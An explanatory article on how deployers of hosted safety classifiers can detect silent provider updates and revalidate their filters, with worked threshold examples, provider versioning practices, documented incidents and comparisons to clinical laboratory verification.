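# Revalidating a safety filter when the provider changes its classifier without notice

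## What a deployer depends on in a hosted safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that scores text or images for harm, so that software can block them, send them to a person or let them through. Many companies that run forums, games or chatbots do not train their own. Their product sends each message to another company, which runs the classifier on its own machines and returns scores. The organisation that builds the product is the deployer, and the organisation that runs and updates the classifier is the provider. Providers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Mistral. Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, handled 500 million requests a day in 2021, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services that used more than five million queries.

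The provider can replace the model behind the same web address, and the deployer's code will keep running as before. A silent update is a change in the classifier's behaviour that the deployer neither chose nor was told about. It can make a product less safe, or far more restrictive, without producing an error message. How a deployer can notice such a change and decide whether the product is still safe depends on which parts of the product's behaviour come from the provider.

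### One message, from the app to a verdict

According to OpenAI's developer guide, when an app sends text to the company's moderation endpoint, the reply contains one overall flag, a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories (harassment, self-harm, violence and so on), and a score between 0 and 1 for each category. A higher score means greater confidence that the text belongs in that category. In *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described how their app sent the endpoint a harmless Portuguese message about clocking in for work, which came back flagged with a violence score of 0.356. The developer guessed that this happened because Portuguese uses the same word for clocking in and for beating someone.

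The deployer's own code then determines what happens to the message. This developer concluded that blocking everything flagged was bad practice, and switched to blocking only what scored above 0.50. The new rule lets the message through, although its score hasn't changed. A deployer's threshold is the score at or above which it treats content as harmful. Hartmann and colleagues describe different ways deployers handle content that reaches the threshold: some have a person decide with the score as a guide, some send only the cases near the threshold to a person, and sites with few staff may simply delete the content. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocking decisions.

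The overall flag also depends on a cut-off, but the provider picks it. A contributor to another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, wrote that OpenAI does not publish its cut-offs and that they are not 0.50, which is consistent with a flag at 0.356. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the company sets its cut-off where the classifier does best on an internal test set, and lets customers apply their own thresholds to the raw scores. That test set may look nothing like the deployer's traffic.

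### Four measures and twenty messages

Suppose a company runs a chat app for students. It sets its threshold at 0.50, blocks messages that score 0.80 or more, and sends those from 0.50 up to 0.80 to a human reviewer. Both groups count as flagged. The company takes 20 messages, has people label each one harmful or harmless, and sends them all to the classifier. (The company and its figures are invented, and 20 messages are far too few to estimate anything in practice.)

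| Message | Human label | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | 0.88 | block |
| 2 | harmful | 0.85 | block |
| 3 | harmful | 0.81 | block |
| 4 | harmful | 0.76 | review |
| 5 | harmful | 0.71 | review |
| 6 | harmful | 0.66 | review |
| 7 | harmless | 0.62 | review |
| 8 | harmful | 0.58 | review |
| 9 | harmful | 0.53 | review |
| 10 | harmless | 0.47 | allow |
| 11 | harmful | 0.44 | allow |
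| 12 | harmless | 0.42 | allow |
| 13 | harmless | 0.36 | allow |
| 14 | harmless | 0.31 | allow |
| 15 | harmful | 0.27 | allow |
| 16 | harmless | 0.22 | allow |
| 17 | harmless | 0.19 | allow |
| 18 | harmless | 0.16 | allow |
| 19 | harmless | 0.13 | allow |
| 20 | harmless | 0.11 | allow |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 1 of 10. Together they make up the operating point, the performance the deployer gets at the threshold in use. Both require human labels, because without them the deployer can't tell messages 11 and 15 from the others that went through.

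AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones, regardless of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Ten harmful and ten harmless messages make 100 such pairs. The harmless message scores higher in nine of them: message 7 outranks four harmful ones, message 10 outranks two, and messages 12, 13 and 14 each outrank message 15. The other 91 are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.91.

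Now let the provider release a version that adds 0.10 to every score, or one that subtracts 0.10. If a harmful message scored *h* and a harmless one *n*, then *h* + 0.10 exceeds *n* + 0.10 exactly when *h* exceeds *n*. No pair changes order, and AUROC cannot move. The same goes for any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. What the app does with the messages is another matter:

| Change to every score | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Blocked | Sent to review |
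|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.91 | 80% | 10% | 3 | 6 |
| + 0.10 | 0.91 | 90% | 30% | 5 | 7 |
| − 0.10 | 0.91 | 60% | 10% | 0 | 7 |

If the rates in this tiny sample held, the app would flag 300 of every 1,000 harmless messages after the upward shift, up from 100. After the downward shift, it misses four in ten harmful messages, and it blocks nothing because the highest score is now 0.78. A provider could still truthfully report that the classifier ranks content as well as before.

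Real services can also rank comments well and still miss much of the hate at their operating point. On Civil Comments, a collection of long comments written by people, Hartmann and colleagues measured almost identical AUROCs for Amazon's service (97.4%) and Perspective (97.2%), yet Amazon's missed 8.1% of the hateful comments and Perspective missed 20.9%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate speech, Perspective had a respectable AUROC of 82.9% but missed 75.4% of the hate, while wrongly flagging only 1.2% of the harmless items. The auditors suspected that threshold settings contributed to such errors.

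### What can change on the provider's side

A uniform shift is the easiest change to reason about, and probably not the most common. Five things can move separately.

Model weights are the learned numbers inside the classifier. New weights can raise one insult's score and lower another's, changing their ranking, so that no single adjustment of the threshold will restore the old behaviour.

The score scale can change while the ranking stays the same, as in the example above. Scales can also differ in their number of levels. Microsoft's *Harm categories* describes a severity scale for text that runs from 0 to 7, and customers can also request a trimmed version with only levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. The trimmed version merges levels 4 and 5, so a rule that treats them differently stops working.

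A provider's flag cut-offs matter only to deployers that act on its flags. A deployer that applies its own threshold to the scores depends more on the score scale staying the same. If a provider rescaled its scores and moved its cut-offs to match, its flags would stay the same, but every customer's own threshold would be wrong. OpenAI and Mistral tell customers that they intend to keep improving the underlying model and that policies built on category scores may need recalibration.

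Category definitions are the provider's written descriptions of what each score covers. The boundaries between categories can be fine. Under OpenAI's definitions, for example, hateful content aimed at chess players counts as harassment, not hate, because chess players are not a protected group. If a provider changes a boundary, content moves from one score to another. Mistral, for instance, has split its category for dangerous and criminal content in two and added one for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get round a model's rules. A deployer's rule that looks up the old combined category by name would then no longer find it.

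Finally, a deployer depends on the processing around the model. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* sets a maximum of 10,000 characters per text, so a deployer has to split longer documents, and a threat may be recognizable only when the pieces are read together. Language coverage is uneven. Microsoft trained its text model on more than 100 languages but designed it to support eight. When a customer sends only an image, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for categories that cover only text. Software cannot distinguish that 0 from one that means "harmless" unless it also reads the field that lists which inputs the score applies to. During a failure, the reply may contain an error instead of scores. Mistral lets customers choose in advance whether such a failure blocks the request. If a deployer's code reads a missing score as zero, it lets every request through during such a failure, perhaps without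 the deployer knowing.

Providers often change several aspects of a classifier at once. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a new model with recalibrated scores, two extra categories and better coverage of non-English languages.

### When the content changes instead

A jump in the number of flagged messages does not prove that the provider changed the classifier. The messages themselves may have changed because of a news event, a new group of users or a newly popular slur. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless items in Civil Comments and 7.2% of those in ToxiGen, but it missed 8.1% of the hate in Civil Comments and 51.9% in ToxiGen. The auditors ran these tests in spring 2024 and again that summer with consistent results, so an update in between is an unlikely explanation.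 If a forum's abusive users moved from open insults to coded ones, the classifier could catch about half as much of their abuse without having changed.

When scores shift on live traffic, the messages may have changed, the classifier may have changed, or both. A deployer can distinguish the two causes by resending a fixed set of messages, since a shift in their scores cannot come from the messages.

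### The laboratory comparison

Medical laboratories depend on their suppliers in a similar way. Their tests typically mix a patient's sample with reagents, chemicals that react with the substance of interest and give a measurable signal. Laboratories buy reagents in manufactured batches, called lots, and a new lot may behave differently from the last. The *Laboratory Test Verification and Validation Toolkit* (2024), from the US Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL), lists some reasons, including different component materials, an unstable component, damage in transport or storage, and incorrect calibration of the new lot. The laboratory controls almost none of this. US federal rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, still require it to check each new lot and shipment of reagents, follow the manufacturer's specifications and "be responsible for results". A deployer is in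 much the same position because its users deal with its product, not with the classifier's provider.

Laboratories also distinguish validation, which establishes from scratch how well a method performs for its intended use, from verification, a smaller test that an already validated method performs as stated in the user's own setting. Under the eCFR rules, a laboratory that adopts an unmodified test with federal clearance or approval only has to verify it, but if the manufacturer supplies no performance specifications, the laboratory must establish them itself. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives one performance figure per category, the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Like AUROC, this figure summarises performance over all thresholds, so a deployer cannot infer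 from it what recall to expect at a threshold of 0.50. The deployer therefore has no stated operating point to verify, and by laboratory standards its first check is closer to a validation.

A laboratory can read a product's lot number on the box, but a deployer may have no equivalent for a hosted classifier. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the lot number must make it possible to trace the product's complete manufacturing history. By contrast, three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues audited disclosed no model date. Unlike a laboratory, which knows when to run its check, a deployer may first have to find out that the classifier has changed.

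People who want to post abuse or extract forbidden instructions adapt to evade the classifier, and Mistral's jailbreaking category exists because of them. A classifier can therefore lose recall even if the provider never updates it, and a collection of last year's abuse becomes less representative of this year's.

A safety classifier differs most from a cholesterol test in what it measures, and this difference is the hardest to engineer around. A patient has a certain amount of cholesterol whichever company makes the reagent, but the harm a classifier measures is defined by a written policy. Microsoft places the sentence "Some people just need to be slapped" at level 3 of its violence scale, and another provider could reasonably put it higher or lower. When the score of such a sentence changes, the classifier may have become worse at applying the policy, or the provider may have changed the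 policy. The deployer can't measure a substance to find out which happened, and has only its own written rules and the labels its own people have given.

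## What providers hold fixed and what they have changed

A deployer could avoid most surprises by staying on one version of the classifier until it had tested the next. This is called pinning. The customer names an exact version in each request, and the provider keeps serving that version after releasing a newer one. Customers who do not pin a version usually use an alias, a name such as "latest" that the provider can point to a new model at any time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek kept one alias for its language model through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

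Some providers of safety classifiers let customers pin the model. Others let customers pin only their own settings, which is easy to mistake for pinning the model.

### OpenAI's dated model and its alias

The examples in OpenAI's developer guide use the alias omni-moderation-latest, so a developer who copies one gets whatever model OpenAI currently serves under that name. In its June 2026 information sheet for developers, OpenAI also lists a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, as available through its API, although *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the alias as the only name available.

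A deployer that wants to stay on the September 2024 model should send the dated name and confirm that the endpoint accepts it. It should also store the model name returned with the scores, because it can differ from the name sent. In OpenAI's forum post from the 2024 launch, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, the example request asks for omni-moderation-latest and the reply is labeled omni-moderation-001. Omitting the name is riskier. A developer who replied to the post found that such requests still got the old model's scores, although OpenAI's reference pages listed the new model as the default.

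Even when a model's name includes a date, customers have to take the provider's word that what it refers to hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own language models and found that none lets an outsider confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifier settings behind a reply match those used in the company's published evaluations. Such checks are technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a content hash, a code computed from the files, so a customer who has noted the hash can later check that it is getting the same files.

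Pinning would matter less if a threshold had the same effect on every model. OpenAI aimed for something like that in 2024, when it calibrated the new model's scores. In a calibrated model, about 70% of the items that score 0.70 violate the policy. OpenAI told forum users that thresholds set on one model "should work very similarly" on later ones. It is more cautious in its current guide, which includes the warning about recalibration.

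The caution is justified, because two calibrated models can spread their scores differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the student chat app from the previous section receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. The old model scores 100 messages at 0.90, and 90 of those are harmful. The new model scores 150 messages at 0.60, and 90 of those are harmful. Both models score everything else at about 0.01, which is also correct, since roughly 1 in 100 of those messages is harmful. At the app's threshold of 0.50, both models have a recall of 90%, but the false-positive rate rises from 1.1% to 6.7%. The app blocks only messages that score 0.80 or higher, so it goes from blocking 100 messages to blocking none. Calibration also depends on the mix of content. A score that corresponds to a 70% chance of harm on OpenAI's test data may correspond to a different chance on messages between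 students.

### What an Amazon guardrail version freezes

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers content filters in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The customer builds a guardrail, a set of settings that determine which categories to filter, how strictly to filter them, and which topics to refuse. The customer can save the guardrail as a version and have its product keep calling that version.

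AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the guardrail that the customer takes once it is satisfied with a set of configurations. The technical reference, *CreateGuardrailVersion*, also describes a snapshot of a configuration. Neither document commits AWS to keeping the underlying model the same, so a deployer should assume that a version freezes only the guardrail's own settings.

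A choice of tiers gives customers somewhat more control. In June 2025 AWS introduced a Standard tier with better detection and wider language coverage, and left existing guardrails on a tier it now called Classic. According to AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), recall for harmful content was more than 15% higher on Standard in the company's own tests. Customers had to opt in to having their requests processed in other regions before they could use Standard, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), so none were moved by accident and they could test the new tier first. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives a reason to stay on Classic that also applies to other providers' filters. A customer may have tuned its thresholds for contextual grounding, a check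 on whether an answer sticks to its source material, on Classic and not re-tested them on Standard.

A tier can still change while its name stays the same. In November 2025, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* that content filters on the Standard tier "now detect" harmful content inside computer code, including comments and variable names. AWS did not say whether this applied to guardrail versions that customers had already saved. If it applied to them, a version saved in October could have blocked code in December that it had let through before, with every setting unchanged.

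When AWS launched the tiers, it also wrote that customers could select guardrail profiles "for controlling model versioning and future upgrades", which sounds closer to a real version pin. But AWS's *Supported Regions for cross-Region guardrail inference*, which lists the profiles, describes each one only as a routing rule. The profile us.guardrail.v1:0, for example, determines which American data centres may handle a request. Every profile on the list ends in v1:0, and AWS doesn't connect that label to any particular model. Perhaps a future v2 will let customers stay on v1, but for now a deployer can't treat the label as a model version.

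Since June 2026, AWS customers have been able to check text without a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced an interface that takes a piece of text and returns scores between 0 and 1, and customers apply their own thresholds to those scores. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* presents not having to track guardrail IDs or versions as an advantage. This saves work, but it leaves deployers without even a guardrail version to record.

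AWS has handled a model change much better in another product, Rekognition, which screens images and video. In 2024 it replaced version 6.1 of the moderation model with version 7. According to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, video customers stayed on 6.1 until 13 May, could try version 7 before then, and could ask for an extension to 10 June. AWS also published a table matching old labels to new ones, which deployers needed because it had merged "Drugs" and "Tobacco" into one label and split "Suggestive" into two. AWS had given no such lead time a year earlier, when its *Amazon Rekognition improves accuracy of content moderation for images and videos* (2023) announced a new model that took effect the same day.

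Rekognition also comes closest to identifying the classifier version behind each result. For some jobs, its response can include the version of the moderation model used, according to AWS's *MediaAnalysisModelVersions*. A deployer that stores this field can at least date the changes that AWS chooses to label.

### Microsoft's Azure filter, and how much notice customers get

Microsoft offers OpenAI's language models on its cloud service, Azure, and by default adds a content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Customers can choose a language model and an API version, but neither choice seems to keep the filter from changing. When Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, asked on Microsoft's forum for a timeline of changes, a volunteer moderator replied that no public changelog exists. According to the volunteer, Microsoft updates the filter's classifiers from time to time,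 doesn't always announce the updates, and can make them without changing the API version. Since February 2025 customers have also been able to name a filter configuration in each request, but this selects the filter's settings, not a particular classifier. All of this comes from a volunteer and isn't a statement of Microsoft's policy, so a deployer that depends on the filter would do well to ask the company directly.

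Jigsaw never let users pin a version of Perspective API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that it retrained the model without publishing a changelog and announced updates only in an online group, where Jigsaw said it could not cover them all.

All nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined give their models dated or numbered names, and eight publish release notes, but only two point out safety-relevant changes in those notes. None ties its content policy to a particular model version, so the definition of a violation can change even for a customer whose model stays the same. These results concern the companies' language-model services in general. One person scored the companies, though a co-author then audited the evidence.

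| Provider and service | What a customer can pin | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | The dated model omni-moderation-2024-09-26 | A standing warning that scores may need recalibration; a public announcement of the 2024 model |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Its own settings and a tier, but no documented model version | Announcements of new features |
| AWS, Rekognition | In 2024, the old video model for a limited time | Same-day announcement in 2023; a dated switch with a chance to test in 2024 |
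| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI filter | Its own filter settings | No public changelog, according to a volunteer moderator |
| Jigsaw, Perspective API | Nothing | Posts about some updates; a dated closure |

### Two changes that certainly came from the provider

The best-documented silent update was also to Perspective. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares published Perspective scores with new scores for the same text. It first examines RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut into a prompt and a continuation, which its makers had scored with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023, the number of prompts above 0.5, the cut-off for calling a prompt toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved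 from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The classifier must have changed, because the text was the same. (The paper gives the drop as 49%, but its counts work out at 46%.)

The scores also moved by different amounts for different attributes. Perspective rates text for several attributes besides toxicity, and the distribution of scores shifted about four times as far for "threat" as for "flirtation". A deployer that used several attributes could not have repaired its rules by moving every threshold by the same amount.

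The size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. RealToxicityPrompts took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's old scale, so it has far more high-scoring sentences than a random sample of web text would. Some of those sentences had high scores only because the old model misjudged them. A new model with different errors would score many of them lower, even if it flagged the same share of web text overall.

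But scores also fell on text that nobody had selected in this way. UDDIA is a method for making language models less toxic. Its developers had reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which is the highest score among 25 outputs for each prompt, averaged over many prompts. A few months after publication, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain the difference.

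The update also changed conclusions that people had drawn from the scores. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to rate the output of 37 models and ranked them by the share that was toxic. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, rescoring the same output changed that share for 13 models and the rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, where first place means least toxic. The models that HELM had added most recently kept their results, which fits a change in Perspective between the earlier scoring and the later one.

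Pozzobon and colleagues had no new human labels to compare with the two sets of scores, so they couldn't tell whether Perspective got better or worse. The later model may have stopped flagging thousands of harmless prompts, started missing harmful ones, or both. They also couldn't tell how many updates came between the two dates by comparing the scores.

Jigsaw will keep Perspective in service until 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the experiment. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so a replacement can still be compared with it. Deployers that still use Perspective have had fair warning, but they will have to fully validate a different classifier.

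OpenAI reported in *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023) that its moderation service was giving wrong results to API customers and in ChatGPT. It went back to "a previous working version" and declared the problem over at 11 a.m. on 20 September. OpenAI gave the start as about 3 p.m. on 19 September, but its first notice is time-stamped 3:30 that morning, so the fault lasted either about 20 hours or more than 31. The return to an earlier version suggests that a new version had caused the fault, although OpenAI did not confirm this.

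OpenAI didn't publish how far the scores were off, in which direction, or for which categories. Those details matter more to a deployer than the exact duration. A company whose software acted on the scores automatically could have let through a day of threats or deleted a day of harmless posts. A company that didn't watch OpenAI's status page could easily have missed the incident.

### Two changes that deployers suspected

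Outside researchers with 100,000 stored scores can be confident that a classifier changed, but a deployer usually has much less evidence. Donoher, who asked Microsoft's forum for a timeline, maintained software that used GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports describing injuries into a structured format. In July 2025, Azure's filter blocked one of these prompts for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time. Donoher left the problem for a couple of weeks, and in August the same prompt passed consistently with the same model and filter settings.

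An unchanged prompt is a good test item, but this one gave different results even on the old filter. At a block rate of 60%, it would pass twice in a row 16% of the time and five times in a row about 1% of the time, so five consecutive passes would be decent evidence of a change but two would not. Donoher didn't say how many consecutive passes there were.

A second explanation is possible because Azure customers can filter both the language model's input and its output. Donoher thought the filter was reacting to the injuries in the prompt. If it was instead reacting to GPT-4's answers, which can vary between runs, that would explain why the block came and went. A change in GPT-4's answers could then have ended the blocks without any change to the filter. The volunteer's reply makes a filter update plausible but doesn't establish that one happened.

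The change improved Donoher's product because a harmless report no longer triggered the filter. Donoher still worried that another "stealth" change could bring the problem back. A single prompt describing injuries also isn't enough to tell whether the filter had become better at reading context or worse at recognising self-harm.

The next case was first suspected to be a filter change but turned into a question of configuration. In January 2026, Lee (2026), an LG Electronics employee, reported in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* that Azure's filter had become less strict although LG had changed nothing. Lee's examples were two short Korean messages, one asking for the latest technology news and the other asking the assistant to look up news about the situation in Yemen. The filter had previously rated them as high-severity violence and blocked them, but now it rated them low and let them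 pass. Lee asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier, whether it had done so on purpose, and whether LG could see a history of changes.

A week later a Microsoft support moderator closed the case after supplying input and output filter settings that blocked the sensitive prompts, testing LG's code with the filter on, and receiving LG's confirmation that this resolved the issue. The moderator summarized the complaint as sensitive prompts getting past a filter with a high threshold, but Lee had reported that the severity rating itself had dropped. The setting for which severities to block would not normally change the rating, so a misconfigured filter probably doesn't explain the drop. The moderator's reply did not say whether the classifier had changed.

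Microsoft may have updated the classifier, LG's deployment may have started using a different filter configuration, or the original observation may have been wrong. Stored ratings for the two messages and a dated copy of the filter settings would have narrowed down the possible explanations considerably.

It's also odd that the case ended with stricter settings. A request for technology news is harmless on any ordinary reading, so the new, low rating was probably more accurate than the old one. Lee had listed improved accuracy among the possible explanations. LG's stated concern was that it could no longer predict what the filter would do, and a more accurate classifier can also cause that problem.

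### An announced change that still caused trouble

A change that a deployer knows about in advance can also cause trouble. In *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that seems to date from October 2025, adharbertwork described trying to move from OpenAI's old moderation model to the new one. The developer's product checked a few thousand items a day against custom thresholds. With the old model, it flagged about 10 a day. In tests with the new one, it flagged about 1,000, almost half of the items, and raising the thresholds had not yet brought the number back down.

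Another user replied that OpenAI had rescaled the scores and that old thresholds no longer applied. A third user gave 27 October as the cut-off date for the old model, so the developer couldn't keep using it indefinitely. Pinning a model version gives developers time to test, but only until the provider retires that version.

This developer was moving from an older model to the calibrated one, not receiving a silent update. The case doesn't contradict OpenAI's assurance that thresholds should carry over, because that assurance applied to models released after the calibrated one. The figures are one person's rough estimates, without labels to show how many of the 1,000 items were harmful. They still illustrate the scale of the problem, because reviewers can't keep up if half a product's traffic suddenly needs review.

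Scores posted under OpenAI's launch announcement show why higher thresholds might not be enough. A developer there compared both models' output, apparently for a single violent and hateful text:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Self-harm | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |

If the student chat app applied its rules to the harassment score, it would have allowed this text under the old model and blocked it under the new one. For threatening harassment, the text would have gone from human review to an automatic block. But the graphic violence score fell by more than half, so an app with a threshold of 0.40 in that category would have stopped flagging the text. The self-harm score rose almost eightyfold but remained far below any threshold a deployer is likely to use. A developer who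 raised all the thresholds together to reduce the number of harassment flags would have weakened the graphic violence filter further.

### How often silent updates happen

Five cases can't establish how often providers change their classifiers. Donoher and Lee wrote to a forum because they happened to notice that a particular message got a different result. Deployers that noticed no change, or whose classifier never changed, didn't write. Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how often they update their classifiers, and a company with good release notes may make more updates than one with poor notes.

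The audit of five moderation services described in the previous section found consistent results in spring and summer 2024, so a classifier can apparently stay stable for months. But Abraham and Bucknall cite studies that found shifts in commercial machine-learning services, including work by Chen and colleagues. None of this evidence gives a deployer a number for deciding how often to check.

Even less is known about how many silent updates do harm. Measuring that requires human labels for a set of items and the classifier's scores on those same items from before and after the change, and none of the five cases has all of these. Perspective's scores fell, but without new labels the change in its recall is unknown. OpenAI said its own scores were incorrect but gave no figures. The prompts that Azure stopped blocking look harmless, which may indicate an improvement, but the people who reported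 them had no matching set of harmful prompts to test.

The reported cases are probably also unrepresentative. If a classifier starts blocking too much, users soon complain and reviewers fall behind. One that misses more abuse produces fewer flags, which a busy company might take for good news. Deployers may therefore be least likely to report the harmful updates.

Outsiders could fill some of the gap by testing the services regularly, but contracts may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either prohibit benchmarking or ban competitive uses broadly enough to cover it. A deployer checking a classifier for its own product is in a different position from a rival publishing a ranking, but it should still read the terms before automating the checks. Once it has stored scores for a fixed set of labelled items, it can find out how often its classifier changes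 from that day on.

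## Verifying the classifier before use and setting limits for change

Stored scores can show a deployer that its classifier has changed. To judge whether the change matters, the deployer also has to know how well the classifier worked before and how much worse it can get before someone has to act. Laboratories settle both points in advance because US law requires the first and their main guideline on new reagents calls for the second.

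### What the laboratory rules require

The rules implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Under their text in the eCFR, a laboratory verifying an unmodified test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared or approved must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision (how closely repeated measurements agree) and reportable range (the span of values the test can measure reliably). It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients.

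A laboratory must fully validate a test if it modifies an approved test, if the FDA never reviewed the test, or if the manufacturer supplies no figures. It must then also determine the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances in a sample interfere with the result.

The laboratory uses these figures to design its routine checks. On each day of patient testing, it normally runs controls, which are samples with a known result. A yes-or-no test needs a positive and a negative control, and a test that gives a number needs two controls at different concentrations. After a complete change of reagents, the laboratory must run its controls before it resumes testing patients.

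In calibration verification, a more thorough check, laboratories run samples with known low, middle and high concentrations to confirm that the test is accurate across its whole range. They must do this at least every six months. They must also do it after a complete change of reagents (unless they can show that new lots affect neither the reportable range nor the controls), after replacing a critical part, and when controls show an unusual shift that the laboratory cannot otherwise explain and correct.

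A deployer that moves from one dated model to another can follow the same order, testing the new model before switching to it. With a silent update, testing comes after the switch, because the new version is already handling live messages before the deployer suspects a change. Of the laboratory's triggers, only an unexplained shift and a scheduled date can still prompt a check. A failed check then also casts doubt on decisions already made, a problem that 42 CFR 493.1282 covers for laboratories.

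### Why a deployer has to validate

CLIA's reasons for requiring validation also apply to content moderation, although the law itself doesn't cover it. A deployer that sets its own thresholds on a commercial classifier typically meets all three conditions.

The student chat app has modified the method. *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), written for inspectors by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that enforces CLIA, lists changes that count as modifications. They include a new cut-off for a semi-quantitative test, which gives graded results rather than exact amounts, and a new purpose, such as using a screening test for diagnosis. The app ignores the provider's flag and applies its own threshold of 0.50, which resembles a new cut-off. Automatically blocking messages at 0.80 resembles a new purpose, because OpenAI, for one, recommends treating scores as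 signals.

No regulator has approved the classifier for this use either. Britain comes closest to having an approval scheme. Under the Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can require a platform to use accredited technology against terrorism and child sexual abuse content, but it has to establish an accreditation scheme first, according to Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*. The UK government published the accuracy requirements for that scheme in September 2026, in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content*. Ofcom had favoured accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). The scheme doesn't cover harassment or self-harm, which a chat app for students has to screen for. Accreditation also wouldn't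 show how a tool performs at the deployer's own threshold on the deployer's own traffic.

The third condition is missing performance figures, and OpenAI publishes neither a recall nor a false-positive rate that a customer could try to reproduce.

A large provider has tested its classifier on far more content than a small company could ever label, and its results are a sensible reason to choose one classifier over another. But the provider didn't test on students' messages, so the company still needs its own results. CMS similarly lets laboratories use the manufacturer's figures as a guideline, but if someone else did the verification, a laboratory still has to show that it agrees with the laboratory's own results. The case for relying on the provider's results would be stronger if the provider published recall and false-positive rates for a dated model at a stated threshold, broken down by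 language. A deployer that used that model at that threshold could reasonably settle for verification.

A deployer doesn't have to repeat the whole validation at every change. Once it has its own figures, it can verify later versions against them. Laboratories treat new reagent lots this way. As CLSI's *User Evaluation of Acceptability of a Reagent Lot Change Implementation Guide* explains, the developer validates each lot before release and the laboratory verifies it on arrival. (CLSI is the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, which publishes guidelines for laboratories.)

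A new reagent lot is supposed to be the same product as the old one, but a provider usually releases a new classifier because it behaves differently, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. A deployer should therefore repeat the full validation if the new version redefines categories, will be used for a new language or purpose, or fails the smaller check.

### The intended use and the cost of each error

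A validation starts with a written statement of what the classifier is for. The student chat app will serve as the worked example from here on, with one fixed set of invented figures. Its students send 100,000 messages a day, of which 0.5% are harmful. At the threshold of 0.50, the classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day this gives:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
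|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |
| Allowed | 50 | 98,505 | 98,555 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags only one harmless message in a hundred, but more than two thirds of its flags are false because harmless messages are far more common than harmful ones.

When the classifier misses a message, a student may receive a threat, or a student who wrote about suicide may get no help. A false flag delays or blocks an ordinary message and takes up a reviewer's time. The company's statement should describe these harms for each category, because missed suicide plans need a stricter limit than missed insults.

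Suppose the company's staff review every flagged message, including blocked ones, and can handle 2,000 a day. Up to 500 of those could be harmful, which leaves room for 1,500 false flags. Dividing 1,500 by 99,500 harmless messages gives 1.5%, which the company adopts as its upper limit for the false-positive rate.

A similar calculation can't set the limit for recall, because nobody can work out how many missed threats a school should tolerate. The company decides to intervene if the filter misses more than 75 messages a day, 50% more than now, which means recall must be at least 85%. This limit is a judgement, and another company might reasonably choose 88%. Writing it down at least lets the people responsible for students' welfare argue about it before anything goes wrong.

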